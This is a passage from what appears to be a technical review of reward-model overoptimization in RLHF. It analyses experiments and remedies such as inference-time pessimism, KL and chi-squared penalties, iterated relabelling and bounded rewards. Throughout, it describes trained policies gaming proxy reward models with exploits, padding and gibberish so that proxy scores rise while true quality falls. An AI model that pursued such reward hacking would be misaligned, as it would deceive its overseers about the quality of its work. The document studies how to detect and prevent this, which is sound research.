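With the right b, the method's gold reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C · ε²), where C is that policy's coefficient. No method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For a fixed b, the guarantee holds however many samples the method draws. But the best b depends on C and ε, which developers may not know. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar result for training, in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on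 a pessimistic estimate succeeds.

In the exploit example, with exploits scored at 6, the best setting of b gives a gold reward of about 1.74. The best KL penalty gives only 0.58, because exponential weights favour extreme scores much more than linear ones do. Best-of-80 gives about 2.1, but best-of-8,192 almost always returns an exploit.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and chemistry questions. These are the percentage gains in accuracy over the starting policy, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of elementary school mathematics problems:

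| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With OASST, accuracy under best-of-n rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Independent error cannot cause such a fall, so on at least some problems OASST's errors must depend on whether the answer is correct. Many of the differences on the other question sets were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the experimenters tuned b but kept n at 8,192.

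InferenceTimePessimism weights responses only by their reward model score and, despite its name, does not measure the model's uncertainty about each one. This means its average gold reward depends only on m(u), the average gold reward of responses with score u. If m never fell as the score rose, best-of-8,192 would almost always do at least as well. InferenceTimePessimism's advantage with OASST therefore suggests that m falls near the highest scores, but a spurious feature or a rare weak point could cause this as easily as a general failure at extreme scores.

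## What remedies for distribution shift show

A reward model learns from one policy's responses, and training then produces a different policy. If extremal Goodhart causes the decline in gold reward, remedies that limit this shift, or adjust the reward model for it, should prevent the decline. Several such remedies do raise gold reward, but they would often be expected to succeed under other mechanisms too, and in one experiment most of the gain came from relaxing a penalty.

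### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward at a given divergence from the starting policy was the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty only made gold reward settle earlier, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

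Stopping early helps under any mechanism that makes gold reward fall, so this finding does not favor extremal Goodhart over the others. The proxy rewards are more informative. At a given divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy rewards but no measurable advantage in gold reward. If random error were the only problem, some of the extra proxy reward would have appeared as higher gold reward. Filler or an exploit could raise the proxy reward and leave gold reward unchanged. Causal and adversarial Goodhart therefore fit this result at least as well as extremal Goodhart.

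Many later experiments compare only the final policies, which end at different divergences. Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue policies got worse as the penalty weakened, and some of Singhal and colleagues' policies got worse without it, but stopping those runs earlier might have helped as much as the penalty did.

Two studies plot gold reward against the policy's divergence from its starting point. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.03 raised the gold reward, so the stronger penalty had stopped the policy too early. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, gold reward under the KL penalty kept rising only while the policy was near its starting point. Both papers also report methods that reached higher gold rewards than any penalty strength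 they tried. So divergence alone doesn't determine gold reward, even if it did across Gao and colleagues' penalty strengths.

### A prediction about fresh labels

Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds of labelling, introduced earlier, follows from their fitted curve. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, each round adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k)

to the gold reward. Adding up the k rounds gives

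gold = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is β · d · log k more than a single round gives. The α term doesn't change, so Gao and colleagues conclude that fresh labels should reduce extremal effects but not regressional ones.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward from a single round peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72. At the same distance, the gold reward is 2.30 with two rounds, 2.85 with three and 3.24 with four.

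The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds add up. The second assumption is based on KL divergence growing roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so that d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

The conclusion about random error depends on that second assumption. Suppose each round uses a new reward model, Uᵢ = V + Zᵢ, where V and all the errors are independent standard normal variables. If each round multiplies the current policy's probabilities by e^(λUᵢ), the final policy weights responses by

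e^(λ(U₁ + … + U_k)).

This is the policy that the developer would get by optimizing the average of the k reward models. Its average gold reward is kλ and its KL divergence from the starting policy is λ²(k² + k)/2, so

gold = d · √(2k/(k + 1)).

One round gives a gold reward of d and four rounds give 1.26d. As rounds are added, the reward approaches 1.41d, which is what a perfect reward model gives. Each of the four rounds moves the policy a distance of λ, but the policy ends only 3.16λ from its start because the reward models' errors point in different directions. Fresh labels can therefore reduce regressional Goodhart too, if training continues from the latest policy and the reward models make independent errors.

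The β term also captures more than the effects that fresh labels can fix. For example, a ceiling on quality bends the gold-reward curve, and relabelling can't raise that ceiling.

### Four rounds of relabelling

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the iterated RLHF experiment that Gao and colleagues had left for others. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies that mostly had 70 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better one, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the results. They then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001). They used eight random seeds for most configurations.

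They compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the proxy | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds combined | Combining all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward | Latest proxy, an ensemble of all proxies, or a proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; ensembles gained most from larger ones |
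| Policy at the start of a round | Original policy, latest policy, or a point between earlier policies | Returning to the original policy was most reliable |

In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, gold reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence, under all three data strategies. The gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained.

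The runs that used only the latest data are the most useful for separating the mechanisms. Their fourth proxy was trained on no more comparisons than the first, yet its policy avoided the collapse. Random error due to too little data can't explain that improvement, although this configuration had only four seeds. The new labels must have helped because of which responses they covered. Extremal Goodhart predicts this, but so does causal Goodhart if the new pairs contrast padded answers with plain ones, and adversarial Goodhart if the new labels expose an exploit.

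The further gain from combining all four rounds is harder to interpret, because combining them also quadrupled the data. Under the limit Aouad and colleagues proposed in 2026, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons could raise the largest possible gain by about 40%, assuming that one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. Training a control proxy on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses would show how much of the gain came from the amount of data.

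The experiment is a less direct test of the formula than it looks. The formula describes rounds that each start from the previous round's final policy, but the best results came from returning to the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this partly to the policy's responses becoming too uniform for further learning. If so, α and β did not stay constant. The rounds were also long enough to overoptimize, whereas the formula predicts a benefit from dividing a fixed distance into shorter rounds. Under the formula, a round that runs past 2.72 times the distance at which gold reward peaks ends with less gold reward than it started with, and repeating it adds to the loss.

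The results from Wolf and colleagues support the broad claim that fresh labels postpone the decline, but they do not confirm the formula or show that regressional effects remain. Diminishing gains fit the log k term, which adds less with each extra round at a fixed distance, but many other explanations predict them too. Wolf and colleagues also did not fit α and β or check whether the α term stayed the same.

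Wolf and colleagues also standardized the proxy and gold rewards and measured how much their distributions differed. The difference rose at high divergence in every round, and fastest in the first. This suggests the error was changing, but it does not measure the error on individual responses. Two unrelated scores with the same normal distribution would show no difference, even though neither could predict the other.

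### Reweighting the old comparisons

Off-policy corrected reward modeling, mentioned earlier, retrains the reward model on the old comparisons. The problem it addresses is that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere may fit later responses poorly, even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy. Each comparison gets the weight

w = π(y₁)π(y₂) / [π₀(y₁)π₀(y₂)],

so that pairs the current policy is more likely to write count for more.

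A toy experiment shows that reweighting can work. The true reward was a wavy function of two numbers, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. With a fixed reward model, true reward rose and then fell. This was clearly extremal Goodhart, because the simple reward model fitted the starting region and failed elsewhere. Reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

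The language model results are less clear. In the main summarization experiment, an 8-billion-parameter gold model compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. The average win rate over three seeds was 62.9% for ordinary PPO, 71.4% for the new method with two stages and 73.6% with three. But the method also changes the KL penalty at each stage, so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. A single-seed experiment tested the changes separately:

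| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset of the value function and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone produced 7.9 of the 9 points that the two-stage method gained. It relaxes the penalty without changing the reward model, so ordinary PPO must have had room to improve against its original reward model. We would expect a policy already past its peak to get worse when the penalty is relaxed.

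The reweighting was also very mild. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the main experiments capped the weights and raised them to the power of 0.001. No weight could then exceed 1.0023, and a pair that had become e^100 times less likely under the current policy still had a weight of 0.90. Uncapped weights with powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend.

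Weights this close to 1 hardly reduce the effective amount of data. This undermines the earlier argument that the method's success counts against random error, because that argument assumed a large reduction. Random error could also explain some of the remaining gain, because a retrained reward model may make partly new errors, and switching to it midway has a similar effect to averaging two models. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the ablation does not include it.

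### Avoiding text unlike the training data

The behavior-supported method restricts which text the policy can generate without directly limiting its distance from the starting policy. A second output on the reward model predicts the next token in the preference data. If a token's predicted probability is almost zero, the method treats it as unsupported and gives it the lowest possible value during training. In theory, this does not change which policy is best among those that use only supported tokens.

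The paper first checks whether the proxy makes more errors when responses contain unsupported tokens. It pairs responses from several training runs with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs whose responses had only supported tokens, but on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported tokens.

Random error alone would not cause this drop in accuracy. With independent standard normal V and Z, accuracy on pairs of one trained and one starting response rises from 75% to about 82% by d = 1, because the trained responses are better on average. The low accuracy on unsupported text is therefore evidence of a different kind of failure. Most of those responses could still have been better than the starting policy's. If the proxy scored nearly all of them higher, 58% accuracy would mean that more than half were in fact better.

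The runs used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. Gold reward kept rising with the behavior-supported method but eventually declined with most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. In the runs that overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens per response increased sharply. The behavior-supported method kept that number low, and its gold reward did not decline even at larger KL divergences than the KL-penalized runs reached.

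This remedy gives the best evidence for extremal Goodhart of any remedy for distribution shift, because it targets unfamiliar text directly. It would also help under adversarial Goodhart when an exploit uses improbable tokens, as gibberish does. Causal Goodhart, through padding, may also contribute, since longer responses have more chances to include an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses and 26% of 300-token responses contain at least one. Counting unsupported tokens per 100 tokens, or comparing responses of equal length, would help separate the effects of padding and unfamiliar text.

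Another comparison in the paper used constrained PPO, which is designed to hold the proxy reward at the level where earlier runs began to overoptimize. The proxy reward stayed near that level, but gold reward kept changing. Training evidently changed the responses in ways that the average proxy score did not show. The policy could have replaced content with filler or drifted into unfamiliar text.

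### Why a χ² penalty can be safer

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ² (chi-squared) divergence. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as optimization that leaves true reward below the base policy's level. They prove that a χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

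A short derivation shows why such a bound is possible. Rescale U and V so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, and let r be their correlation. Then U = rV + Q, where Q has mean 0, variance 1 − r² and no correlation with V. The χ² divergence is

χ² = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²],

which equals C − 1 in terms of the coverage coefficient that Huang and colleagues use. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average of Q by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Therefore

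E_π[V] ≥ (E_π[U] − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

A higher correlation makes the subtracted term smaller, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

KL divergence cannot give the same protection when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. In the earlier example with P(U > t) = 1/t³, a policy gained 15 points of proxy reward by making scores above a threshold more common:

| Threshold | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
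|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | About 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | About 100,000,000 |

Raising the threshold brings this policy's KL penalty close to zero but greatly increases its χ² penalty. The χ² bound holds for any proxy with finite variance, including this one.

The guarantee is very conservative when the error is only random. With independent standard normal V and Z, exponential weighting at 2 nats raises gold reward by 1.41 standard deviations, but the bound still allows a fall of 4.5. A developer who required a guaranteed improvement would therefore stop optimizing much too early.

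Laidlaw and colleagues compared χ² and KL penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In all four, the proxy initially correlated with true reward, but the correlation broke down under optimization and true reward fell below the base policy's level. The χ² penalty often achieved higher true reward than the KL penalty and tended to be less sensitive to its coefficient. For the control tasks, they recommend penalizing changes in the states the policy visits as well as changes in its actions, since the same action can have different consequences in different states.

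Success with a χ² penalty doesn't show that the error has heavy tails. In the earlier example with rare exploits, the linear weights that this penalty produces did far better than the best KL penalty, even though no error exceeded 8 points. The breakdown in correlation isn't clear evidence of extremal Goodhart either, because in the length–informativeness model, filler breaks the correlation between length and quality without any response being extreme. Random error with a linear m(u) is a poorer explanation, because it implies that two penalties that weight responses only by score give the same gold reward at the same average proxy reward.

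### Bounded rewards

Changing the reward's scale is another way to limit the effect of very high scores. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared common methods and concluded that a reshaped reward should be bounded and should rise quickly before gradually levelling off. Their method, Preference as Reward, subtracts a central value from the score and applies the sigmoid function. If the central value is the score of a reference answer, the result is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the new response to that answer. In tests with PPO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it consistently outperformed the other reshaped rewards.

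With a central value of 0, raising the score from 0 to 3 increases the reshaped reward by 0.45, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045. The policy is therefore still rewarded for improving ordinary answers, but gains little from extreme scores.

In the same exploit example, which has no heavy-tailed error, applying the sigmoid raises the best gold reward under a KL penalty from 0.58 to about 1.66, at β ≈ 0.055. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.033, gold reward falls to 1.30 because exploits still score slightly higher than everything else. Bounding rewards can therefore help with a rare exploit as well as with heavy tails. It may also make PPO more stable by shrinking differences in reward, which could improve results whatever kind of errors the reward model makes.

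Best-of-n would help separate these explanations, because the sigmoid doesn't change which response best-of-n returns. If gold reward declines under best-of-n but not under PPO with the bounded reward, the reward model still ranks some bad responses too high, and the bound only limits how much reward the policy gains from them.
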